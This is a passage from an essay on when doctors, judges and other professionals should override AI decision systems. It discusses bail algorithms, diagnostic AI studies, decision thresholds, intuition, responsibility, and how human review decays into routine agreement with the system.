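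So the value of a second reader depends on how often she errs and how much her errors differ from the system's. A mediocre doctor who examines the patient may catch more of the system's errors than an excellent doctor who has only the same image as the system.

### When one error is worse than the other

Counting correct answers treats an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a cancer is five times as bad. If the system's answer is "cancer" and the radiologist wants to leave the spot alone, overriding it spares some healthy liver if she is right but leaves a tumour if she is wrong. She should override only if she is more than five-sixths sure that the spot is a cyst. If the system's answer is "cyst", she should override it if she thinks the chance of cancer is more than one in six.

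Overrides that are usually wrong can still be justified when a missed cancer does five times as much harm as an unnecessary operation. Suppose that half of the 1,000 spots are cancers and half are cysts, and that the radiologist and the system are each as accurate on cancers as on cysts. In 170 cases, the system answers "cyst" and she answers "cancer". If she overrides it in all of them, she finds 35 cancers and causes 135 unnecessary operations, and the number of correct answers drops from 900 to 800. But missing those 35 cancers would have done as much harm as 175 unnecessary operations, so her patients are better off even though about four in five of these overrides are wrong.

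That conclusion holds only if the system's label doesn't already reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Many systems calculate a probability and convert it into a label at some cut-off. If the developers chose to label a spot as cancer whenever the probability exceeded one in six, they have already allowed for the greater harm of a missed cancer, and the radiologist would count that harm twice if she lowered the cut-off further.

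The choice of cut-off also creates disagreements that no track record can settle. Suppose the radiologist and the system both put the chance of cancer at 30%. The system's cut-off is one in six, so it answers "cancer", but she thinks an operation on this frail patient is worth the risk only if the chance is above one in two. Their disagreement is about how likely cancer must be to justify surgery. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, where they call the choice of a risk threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". A judge may accept that someone has a 35% risk of reoffending and still override a recommendation to detain them, because the judge thinks that risk is too low to justify detention.

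A test of whether overrides improve accuracy has to separate a judge's predictive skill from her leniency. A lenient judge will release more people who go on to offend than a strict algorithm would, even if she predicts just as well.

### Broken legs

A professional will be right in more than half of her overrides only if she knows something that the system's answer doesn't already reflect. The most obvious candidate is private information, meaning facts about the case that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the formula.

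A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula. The formula's inputs do not include it, anyone can verify it, and it almost settles the question by itself, so no one has to judge finely how much weight to give it. Few people break a leg on any given day, so the formula's designer would have had little data on what such people do in the evening. The formula could therefore be excellent on average and still fail in this case.

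Most private information is much weaker than this. Suppose the radiologist overrides the system in the 60 cases where she has an old scan that it never received, and she is right in 40 of them. She is right in only 30 of the other 280 disagreements, or 11%. If she also overrides when a patient has an odd history or seems unusually well, and these signs mean nothing, each extra override has the same 11% chance of being right. About 25 of them would cancel the gain of 20 correct answers from the old scans. If she overrode in half of the 280 cases, the total number of correct answers would fall to 810.

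Professionals tend to see too many broken-leg exceptions. Almost every patient or defendant is unusual in some way, so someone who already disagrees with the system will usually find a feature that seems to justify an exception. To judge whether the feature does justify one, she would need to know how often the system is wrong in cases with that feature, and she has rarely seen enough of them. Feedback can also be one-sided. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, she never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

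Private information is also mixed with noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish recorded facts, which both the judge and the algorithm can use, from two things that affect only the judge. One is unrecorded facts that bear on the outcome, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. The other is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. But a judge mostly infers remorse from demeanour, so she may be unable to tell how much of her impression of the defendant is evidence.

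### Bail judges

The best field evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

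Angelova and colleagues first accounted for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she was more lenient would match it on this test, while one who disagreed about which defendants were dangerous would do better or worse.

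The harder problem was that nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court rotated judges through shifts, so the assignment of judges was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released.

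They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Around 69% of the judges did worse than a random choice of the same number of defendants. If the city had released every defendant, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among those the judges released.

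The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but the standard error is six percentage points, so the true share could be about 20% or close to zero. Still, the differences between judges look real. Those who did well against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. That is hard to reconcile with Millar and Kerr's view that a successful override is just luck.

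The better judges differed from the others in using information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which judges were better, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included some facts the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts that the first algorithm also used. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs, which shows that whatever else the better judges drew on was helping them.

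Several of the weaker judges' mistakes look like false broken legs, meaning cues that seemed to justify an override but didn't. These judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable improvement in their results. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money.

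Aims other than preventing misconduct probably don't explain the judges' worse results. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only that aim, and the results barely change when Angelova and colleagues count only violent offences or weight each offence by its social cost. The better judges also tended to be fairer to non-white defendants, so the weaker ones were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

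### Doctors who see the same image

The bail judges had extra information and mostly used it badly, but the doctors in one hospital study had almost none. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images of eardrums, then to diagnose the same images three months later with an AI system's answers in front of them. The doctors saw no patients or medical histories, and they spent a median of three seconds on each image.

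The system was right on 95% of the images. Without it, the professors were right on 79%, the senior residents on 65% and the junior residents on 54%. In 499 of 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the system's answer. The doctors accepted the system's answer in 79.2% of these cases.

| | Disagreements | Accepted the system's answer | Right after accepting | Right after rejecting |
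|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 65.8% | 96.0% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 95.2% | 16.7% |
| All | 499 | 79.2% | 95.9% | 31.7% |

All three groups were right in fewer than half of their rejections. The break-even point is a little below half here, because the doctors chose among three diagnoses, and replacing one wrong answer with another does no harm. By that standard, the professors and senior residents may have lost little accuracy by rejecting the system's answer, but the junior residents clearly lost some. If the doctors had always accepted the system's answer, they would have been right on about 89% of the 499 disagreements, instead of 83%.

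The doctors did have a real ability to sense when the system was wrong, though. It was wrong in only 4% of the cases where they accepted its answer, and the published counts imply that it was wrong in roughly a third of those where they rejected it. But the system made mistakes so rarely that this ability wasn't strong enough to justify 104 rejections. We would expect the same result whenever moderately skilled people work with a very good system.

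People can also do worse than chance at finding a system's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Such overrides would discard more correct answers than random overrides would.

The system would probably perform somewhat worse in a clinic than it did in Yi and colleagues' study. They kept only images on which two experienced otologists had independently agreed, which removed many ambiguous cases. Three professors are also too few to show how ear specialists in general respond. Since every doctor first read the images without the system, some of the improvement on the second reading may have come from practice.

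### A system that is better on average but worse on hard cases

A professional may be able to improve on a better system without private information if she can recognise a type of case on which the system is weak. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether to use drugs that raise their blood pressure. Judged on the records of 6,928 patients, the system's choices were better overall than those of the doctors who had treated them. But its advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

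Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States between four and six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five experts had rated every treatment in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating. Without the AI system, physicians made the optimal choice 47.1% of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation and were free to ignore it made the optimal choice 56.3% of the time.

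The 25-point gap between following the advice and using it shows how misleading it can be to test a system without its users. The evidence that the advice helped is weaker, because the difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant. Two less direct ways of presenting advice did no better than no advice. Physicians made optimal choices 47.9% of the time when they saw a list of treatments to consider, and 42.9% of the time when they saw treatments to avoid.

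When the recommendation was poor, the physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about the drugs. They chose this kind of option, which the yes-or-no example leaves out, in 39% of these cases, compared with 26% when they had no advice. These choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, and a few participants described this. But physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the system recommended, and this shift was about as large when the recommendation was poor, which is a sign of automation bias.

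This experiment shows that a system with a better overall record than doctors can still do worse than them on a group of patients that a hospital could identify beforehand. For those patients, the track-record argument supports relying on the doctor. The experiment doesn't show doctors beating a better system, since the system was worse than they were on these six cases.

### A system that answers a different question

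Overriding can also help when the system accurately predicts something slightly different from what the professional has to decide. Child protection workers in the United States have a few minutes to decide which reported families to investigate, and they cannot visit them all. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams of workers in one county could consult an algorithm for some families but not others. The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

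Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or simply choosing the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to the new allegation and to what had changed.

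Grimon and Mills suggest that the algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers also considered whether a visit would help. A child with a long history of contact with the agency can have a high score even if another investigation would change little. A worker who passes over that child in favour of one with a lower score may be making a good decision without disputing either score.

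The trial is strong evidence that the algorithm helped the workers, but less direct evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what the algorithm would have done. They concluded that the teams probably did better. They also calculated that making investigations mandatory above a certain score would not have helped.

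Similarly, an algorithm can alert college advisers that a student is likely to drop out, but it does not show whether she needs money, a different course or a conversation with her instructor. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined an advising programme at Georgia State University that combined such alerts with frequent meetings. In a randomised trial of 1,037 students, the programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points after six years.

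The five advisers logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. By this measure, about two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes mention family circumstances, career plans and unpaid bills, details that a system working from administrative records would probably lack.

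This is good evidence that the advisers had private information, but it doesn't prove that they used it well. Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing their test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. An adviser might offer tutoring to students who seem discouraged, and those students might later do badly with or without it. Her choices would then be related to their results without improving them. The trial can't show whether the advisers' choices helped either, because it compared the whole programme with ordinary advising. Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven participating institutions to see significant gains.

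### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

Even accurate private information can be useless for a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, criticise studies that look for "residual expertise", meaning anything a human knows that helps predict the outcome beyond what the model provides. A better prediction benefits a hospital only if someone acts differently because of it.

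Suppose the system puts the chance of cancer at 40%. Missing a cancer is again five times as bad as an unnecessary operation, so the surgeon should operate if the chance is above one in six, or about 17%. The radiologist's reading will either lower the figure to 25% or raise it to 55%, with equal probability. Over many patients, her readings would make the hospital's predictions noticeably more accurate. But both figures are above 17%, so the surgeon will operate whichever way she reads the scan, and there is no point in waiting for her answer.

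Suppose a sharper reading would move the probability of cancer to either 10% or 70%. The surgeon should still operate at 70%, but at 10% he should leave the spot alone. Operating at 10% would carry a 90% chance of being unnecessary, while leaving the spot would carry a 10% chance of missing a cancer, which is as bad as a 50% chance of an unnecessary operation. Shah and colleagues call the difference of 0.4 boundary regret, the loss from sticking with the system's choice once the human's information is in. The reading has an even chance of giving 10%, so on average it is worth 0.2 unnecessary operations avoided.

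Shah and colleagues prove this in general. For any decision among a fixed set of options, the value of consulting a human equals the expected boundary regret, which is zero unless some answer the human might give would make a different option best. The result is a version of a known theorem about the value of information, and it assumes that someone combines the system's probability and the human's reading correctly. To know that her reading justifies 10% rather than 25%, the surgeon would in practice need data on how often she has been right.

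They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a neural network and five radiologists who looked for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' readings added a lot of predictive information on average. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, radiologists who added more information also tended to improve decisions more, with a correlation of 0.48. The relationship disappeared when the same scans, radiologists and network were assessed with a false alarm treated as five times as bad as a miss, so that treatment made sense only above a probability of five in six. In 18 of the 25 combinations, no reading would then have changed any decision. Among the cases where the radiologist and the network disagreed most, 97% had no estimated decision value.

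This weakens the case for the obvious policy of asking for human review wherever the human and the system disagree strongly. It also limits what tests like the one on the college advisers can establish, because they were designed to detect information, not to measure its effect on outcomes. In the X-ray study with equal costs, sending the radiologists the 10% of cases with the highest expected boundary regret produced about 88 more correct decisions per 1,000. Choosing cases by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction produced only about 45 more, barely better than choosing at random.

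Those gains are so large partly because the network was weak. Reviewing half of the cases added 33 percentage points, so the network alone can have been right in at most two-thirds of cases. The correct answer for each scan was also defined as the majority view of the other four radiologists, which favours the human readers. Overriding a more accurate system should gain less. When Shah and colleagues tested highly accurate classifiers on everyday photographs, the classifiers' probabilities were rarely close to a decision threshold, and the correlation between human expertise and decision value fell to almost nothing under every set of costs. If the liver system puts the chance of cancer at 95%, the smooth outline that the radiologist noticed would have to be very strong evidence to stop the surgeon from operating.

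## What is at stake for the professional whose intuition conflicts with the system

If we only calculate whether overriding improves the hospital's results, we treat the radiologist as just a second source of information. But she also has to give the surgeon an answer and vouch for it. Suppose that tonight she has no old scan or any other information that the system lacks. The two track records favour deferring to the system, but the spot still looks to her like a cyst.

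The philosophers de Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, call concerns like the radiologist's "existential" because they involve how a technology changes the way people understand themselves and their role. She may wonder what her training is for if a system classifies liver spots better than she does, and who is really acting when she signs a report that contradicts her own reading.

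### Answering for either choice

If the radiologist overrides the system, she has to justify going against something she knows has a better record than hers. Misreading this spot would have been an ordinary mistake before the hospital bought the system, but now she would be making it despite a warning. De Boer and Kudina expect doctors in this position to find it harder to disagree with a system and to start distrusting their own judgment.

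If she defers, she recommends an operation that looks to her like a mistake. Pozzi and colleagues point out that doctors have to be able to give patients the reasons for a treatment. The only reason she can give is the system's record.

Deferring should trouble her less once she takes the system's record into account. The system is usually right when the two disagree, so she ought to conclude that the spot is probably cancer. She would then be recommending what she thinks best on balance. But even if she sets her own reading aside, as preemption requires, the spot will still look like a cyst to her. She has to act against a strong impression of the kind she has spent years learning to take seriously.

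### What an intuition is worth

She may be responding to more than the smooth outline. Experts often know more than they can put into words. Millar and Kerr, following the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, hold that people acquire this tacit knowledge only by doing the work.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed about when to trust intuition, though they had expected to disagree. Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong.

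They start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so a good move can occur to him before he has worked through the alternatives. Their best medical example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where nurses could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. A doctor who had dismissed the nurses' hunches because they couldn't explain them would have ignored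 good evidence.

Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Experts can also be inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, just as an imitation of the weaker bail judges outperformed those judges. The models probably did better because they applied each clinician's rules the same way every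 time.

A skilled hunch and an illusory one can feel the same, so Kahneman and Klein give no weight to how confident an expert feels. They ask whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable, and whether the expert has practiced in it for a long time with quick and clear feedback. They consider medicine fairly predictable and the future value of a single stock essentially unpredictable. Feedback can be missing even where prediction is possible. Collins notes in *Expertise* that judges don't quickly find out how their parole decisions turn out, so they have less chance to develop a reliable intuition about parole.

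When the radiologist answers "cancer", a laboratory can examine what the surgeon removes, so she gets better feedback than when she answers "cyst". She has therefore had less chance to correct her sense that a spot is harmless, which is the intuition that now conflicts with the system.

Even an intuition that passes Kahneman and Klein's test may be worth less than the system's answer. Passing means the intuition probably contains information, but the system may have more. Stable patterns and prompt, clear outcomes also make a task suitable for training a machine, so the fields where intuition deserves the most trust may also be the ones where systems perform best.

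### The "enslaved" user

Perhaps the radiologist isn't responsible for what she decides under these conditions. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher van den Hoven worries that computer users may come to depend so heavily on their tools that they can't think for themselves about what is right, or account to others for what they have done. He calls such users "epistemically enslaved" in a 1998 chapter.

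Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out and criticises van den Hoven's argument. In that argument, an enslaved user has good reason to believe the system's answers but cannot check them. She also works in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, where nobody can follow everything the system does, the system may contain hidden errors, and she must decide quickly without outside help. The radiologist is in a similar position during her few minutes on the phone with the surgeon, although she does have her own reading.

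Van den Hoven argues that such a user cannot decide for herself what to do, or fully justify it to anyone else, because she doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts as true. He considers both abilities part of moral autonomy. He concludes that she is not morally responsible if she acts on a wrong answer and disaster follows.

Rooksby replies that this would excuse far too many people. Everyone relies on experts and objects they can't check, and by van den Hoven's standard she would be enslaved to her mechanic, her power tools and her glasses. Only the time pressure sets his cases apart, and plenty of other work involves time pressure.

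She also denies that the system forces its user to believe anything. She borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to reason and act as if it were. An air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear might still believe her eyes, but accept the computer's answer because it is generally far more reliable than she is. The example is awkward, because a controller who can see the plane has the kind of evidence that might justify an override. But the distinction fits the radiologist well. She can accept "cancer" and act on it while the spot still seems to her to be a cyst. If the operation proves unnecessary, she would have to defend deferring as a reasonable decision rather than claim she had no choice.

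Even someone who can't avoid a false belief may be free to choose how to act on it. Rooksby discusses a case in which French police officers shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly identified the car as stolen. She is willing to grant that the officers could not have known about the error, but the computer had not recommended shooting. The radiologist has a little of this freedom, because she could tell the surgeon that she and the system disagree and how often each is right. The surgeon would still have to cut out the spot or leave it, though, and Rooksby accepts that some users have no real choice.

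Van den Hoven still gave users a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they will be able to do their job without causing harm. For example, a radiologist who can't question the system during a night shift could have asked beforehand how the developers tested it. Rooksby thinks this demands too much of individuals, since even a system's designers can't guarantee that it is free of errors. The duty might also require a junior employee to check whether her superiors had entered accurate information. Rooksby would give the duty to the organisation, which can assign it to particular people along with the time and training they need.

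Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, argue that a clinician who cannot assess a system's output on the spot may have a moral obligation to comply with it, because she could not justify the risk of refusing. This goes further than the 1998 account, in which the enslaved user only had an excuse. The argument works only if the system has a better record than the clinician, since otherwise complying could be the risk she couldn't justify. With that condition added, it closely resembles Millar and Kerr's case for deferring. But Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven call the clinician's dependence harmful, and they look for ways to address it through the design of her working environment.

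### Losing the sense of deciding

A professional can be responsible for a decision without feeling responsible for it. Kerr (2018), in *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers*, fears that this will happen to doctors who work with AI. He borrows the term "agentic shift" from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. After an agentic shift, people see themselves as carrying out someone else's decision. The shift is appealing partly because it relieves the moral strain of deciding.

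Kerr noticed the change in himself when he used satellite navigation on French motorways for the first time. He followed the instructions even when he was clearly going the wrong way, and whenever he tried to challenge the device, he eventually gave in. He vowed to stop using it when he got home to Canada, but he kept using it, and his sense of direction got worse. He suspects the process reinforces itself, because people who get used to carrying out a machine's decisions start to see the machine as an authority.

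This is one driver's story, and Kerr offers his claim about doctors as a hypothesis. The driver also both followed an instruction and stopped feeling responsible for the result, but the two need not go together. Following the device may well have been the best policy on unfamiliar motorways. A radiologist could defer on every small spot and still regard each recommendation as her own.

Some clinicians do seem to work at keeping that sense of agency. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes a study of healthcare professionals in Danish hospitals who used AI in clinical imaging. They often made their own assessment before consulting the system, double-checked its outputs, and sometimes held off accepting an answer until they could reconcile it with what they saw. The article attributes this to their need to feel in charge rather than to distrust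 of the system. It also links their unease to authorship, since interpreting an image and making the decision are part of what gives their work meaning. The article doesn't report how many clinicians took part or how the researchers gathered their evidence, so it can't show how common these habits are or whether they last.

Kerr and Gruben's *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019) compares the doctor's position with that of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Traditionally, a relative or another substitute decides for such a patient, guided by the patient's known wishes and values. Health providers are now moving towards supported decision-making, in which friends and family explain the options and the patient still decides. Kerr and Gruben think doctors are moving the other way, from making their own decisions towards having AIs decide for them.

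Kerr and Gruben cite research in which people without authority over their own decisions felt helpless and inadequate. In a small Australian study, people with brain injuries or intellectual disabilities gained confidence when they had support to decide for themselves. Kerr and Gruben suggest that doctors might suffer similar losses if AI replaces their judgment. This stretches the evidence a long way, because a doctor who defers to AI on a scan still makes the decisions about her own life.

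The comparison is weakest on risk. Writers on disability use the phrase "dignity of risk" for a person's right to make choices that others consider unwise. Kerr and Gruben want doctors to have a similar right, because they think medicine has advanced through doctors who took risks that made sense to them. But patients who choose unwisely mainly endanger themselves, while a radiologist who overrides the system endangers someone else. Kerr and Gruben acknowledge that the dignity considerations differ. A doctor with a promising unorthodox idea can also test it in a trial with consenting patients, which would teach other doctors more than a lone override.

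### When handing over the choice is a relief

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that giving up responsibility can be a benefit in tragic choices, where a person can meet one moral obligation only by failing another. A doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Whichever she chooses, she may always feel that she failed the other.

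People facing such a choice can pretend it isn't tragic, take responsibility and live with the guilt, or hand the choice to someone else, who may then suffer instead. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising posts so that other people don't have to. As far as anyone can tell, machines don't suffer, so Danaher thinks delegating some tragic choices to them would spare people distress, provided nobody then insists on finding a person to blame.

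The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't reduce responsibility, so hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers with the case of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Their decision to use an arbitrator can be blameless even if the division isn't, and people use arbitrators to keep those two decisions separate. He also doubts that anyone should take the blame for a tragic choice.

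Danaher's account of tragic choices doesn't cover the liver spot, and he doesn't claim that it does. The radiologist and the system disagree about a fact, which a laboratory could settle. In a tragic choice, the losing obligation doesn't go away. Danaher explains this with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who wants to spend the same summer in Aruba and in New York may choose Aruba and still regret missing New York, whereas someone who believes he married on a Friday simply drops the belief when he learns that it was a Saturday.

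The need to choose a machine makes delegation harder to defend, even for tragic choices. Danaher would use only a reliable system that takes the competing values into account, but no track record can establish reliability where there is no right answer. A system could reliably apply a policy for allocating ventilators, but then the people who wrote the policy would have made the tragic choice. Danaher considers the objection that programming a machine forces people to spell out such trade-offs, and replies that designers could leave some systems opaque. Opacity might comfort the staff, but the patients who lost out would find the decision harder to challenge.

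Danaher's argument suggests one way to help the radiologist. If the hospital openly adopted a rule that the system's classification of small spots is final, people with time to think would have made the choice, and she would not have to make it alone in a few minutes. But if the hospital leaves her with the final say and expects her always to defer, she may take the blame for decisions she barely controls. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

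### If only results count

The dilemma largely disappears if a radiologist's job is simply to get as many diagnoses right as possible, because deferring to a better system is then good work. Radiologists already think this way about laboratories. When a tissue sample contradicts a radiologist's reading of a scan, she corrects the report without doubting the value of her training. De Boer and Kudina quote a defender of medical AI who warns that when doctors value explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

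This seems right for the liver spot. The radiologist's sense of authorship does nothing for a patient with a tumour, and her discomfort is a poor reason to leave the tumour in. But her discomfort may still be a reason for the hospital to arrange her work differently.

Many professional tasks have results that are harder to count. Delacroix, writing about lawyers, rejects a "minimalist understanding" of the professions, which holds that better and more accessible services would be enough to justify automating them wholesale. She thinks lawyers have a particular responsibility to clients who are vulnerable in their hands, and that designers should build systems that help lawyers meet it. *Why care resists coding* (2026) raises a similar concern about medicine, where a system that processes a patient's history as data points can miss what the illness means in that person's life.

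Someone who defines a profession by its results could reply that these are results too, and that a hospital or law firm should count them. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for deferring, because the system's record covers only measured results. A radiologist can defer to the system on whether a spot is cancer without deferring to it on whether a frail patient should have the operation.

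Judges face this problem more often than radiologists do. When a judge releases a defendant, a later arrest can show that a low risk score was misleading. But if she follows a system's recommendation and imposes a sentence she thinks is too harsh, no later event or lab result will show her whether the sentence was just.

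## How review turns into routine agreement

By her third year with the system, the radiologist rarely makes her own reading, so she rarely has one to weigh against the system's. Nobody told her to stop. She could have stopped gradually, through small adjustments that each seemed sensible at the time.

### From checking to signing

At first the radiologist reads every scan carefully and compares her answer with the AI system's. The system is usually right, even when they disagree. A careful reading takes several minutes and hardly ever changes the report, so she begins to spend less time on scans where the system's answer looks plausible.

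Then she starts reading the system's answer first and glancing at the scan to confirm it. The recommendation is now the default, and she needs a reason only to override it. Eventually she rarely looks hard enough to find one, so she stops overriding the system even though she still has the right to.

A radiologist could come to agree routinely with an AI system through reasonable deference, automation bias or both. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when other evidence contradicts it. If the radiologist has compared the system's track record with her own and decided to follow it on small spots, she is deferring. She also shows automation bias if she accepts the label "cancer" when an old scan on her screen shows the same spot unchanged for five years.

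Researchers have mostly tested single steps of this sequence in short experiments, rather than following the same professionals for years. But hospitals that have a doctor review AI output rely on her to do it effectively and consistently, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that people don't always do so.

### Why better systems get less scrutiny

A more accurate system leaves its reviewer fewer errors to find. Suppose again that the radiologist is right on 70% of spots and that her errors are independent of the system's. A careful reading takes her five minutes.

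| System's accuracy | System's errors per 1,000 spots | Errors she could correct | Disagreements in which she is right | Reading time per correctable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 21% | 71 minutes |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 11% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 2% | 12 hours |

At 99% accuracy, even a perfect reviewer would find only one error in a hundred cases. This radiologist would find fewer, because she would misread some of those too. She would disagree with the system on 304 of the 1,000 spots and be wrong on 297 of them. She would correctly learn from experience that her doubts are nearly always mistaken.

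She would also be unlikely to suffer for skipping the check. If the system is 90% accurate, 50 unchecked cases will almost certainly include an error, but at 99% accuracy there is a 60% chance that they include none. And if the system misclassifies a tumour as a cyst, months may pass before anyone finds out.

Patients may still be better off with the more accurate system, which gets 990 spots right with no review. The 90% system gets at most 970 right, even if the radiologist overrides it perfectly. But the hospital loses its safeguard when the radiologist stops looking. If a new scanner made the system less accurate for some patients, she would be slow to notice, and her signature would still make it look as if a doctor had checked each result.

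Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of this incentive. A recruiter can accept an AI system's assessment of a candidate or make the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good enough. She checks only if the system is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. Suppose the effort of checking matters a tenth as much to her as a correct decision, so she checks only when the chance of error is above 10%. If the system has a 15% chance of being wrong about each candidate, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better system has only a 5% chance, she checks none and is right 95% of the time.

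In this model, the recruiter makes no mistakes when the system is useless, because she checks everything, or when it is perfect, because she doesn't need to check. She does worse with systems in between. This result assumes that effort always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension under more realistic assumptions, but a radiologist who is right only seven times in ten has much less to gain from checking than this recruiter does.

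Dell'Acqua also tested the idea in an early experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose ability the OECD had measured, so each application had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others used a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those using AI knew how accurate their system was.

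Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application, followed the AI's recommendations more often and judged applicants less accurately than those with the 75% system. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, not in a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either system did better than those without AI, and those with the perfect system did best.

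The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to a system's known accuracy, even within an hour. It does not show that their vigilance declined over time. Recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half of the main task, but their accuracy barely changed.

### When the advice is wrong

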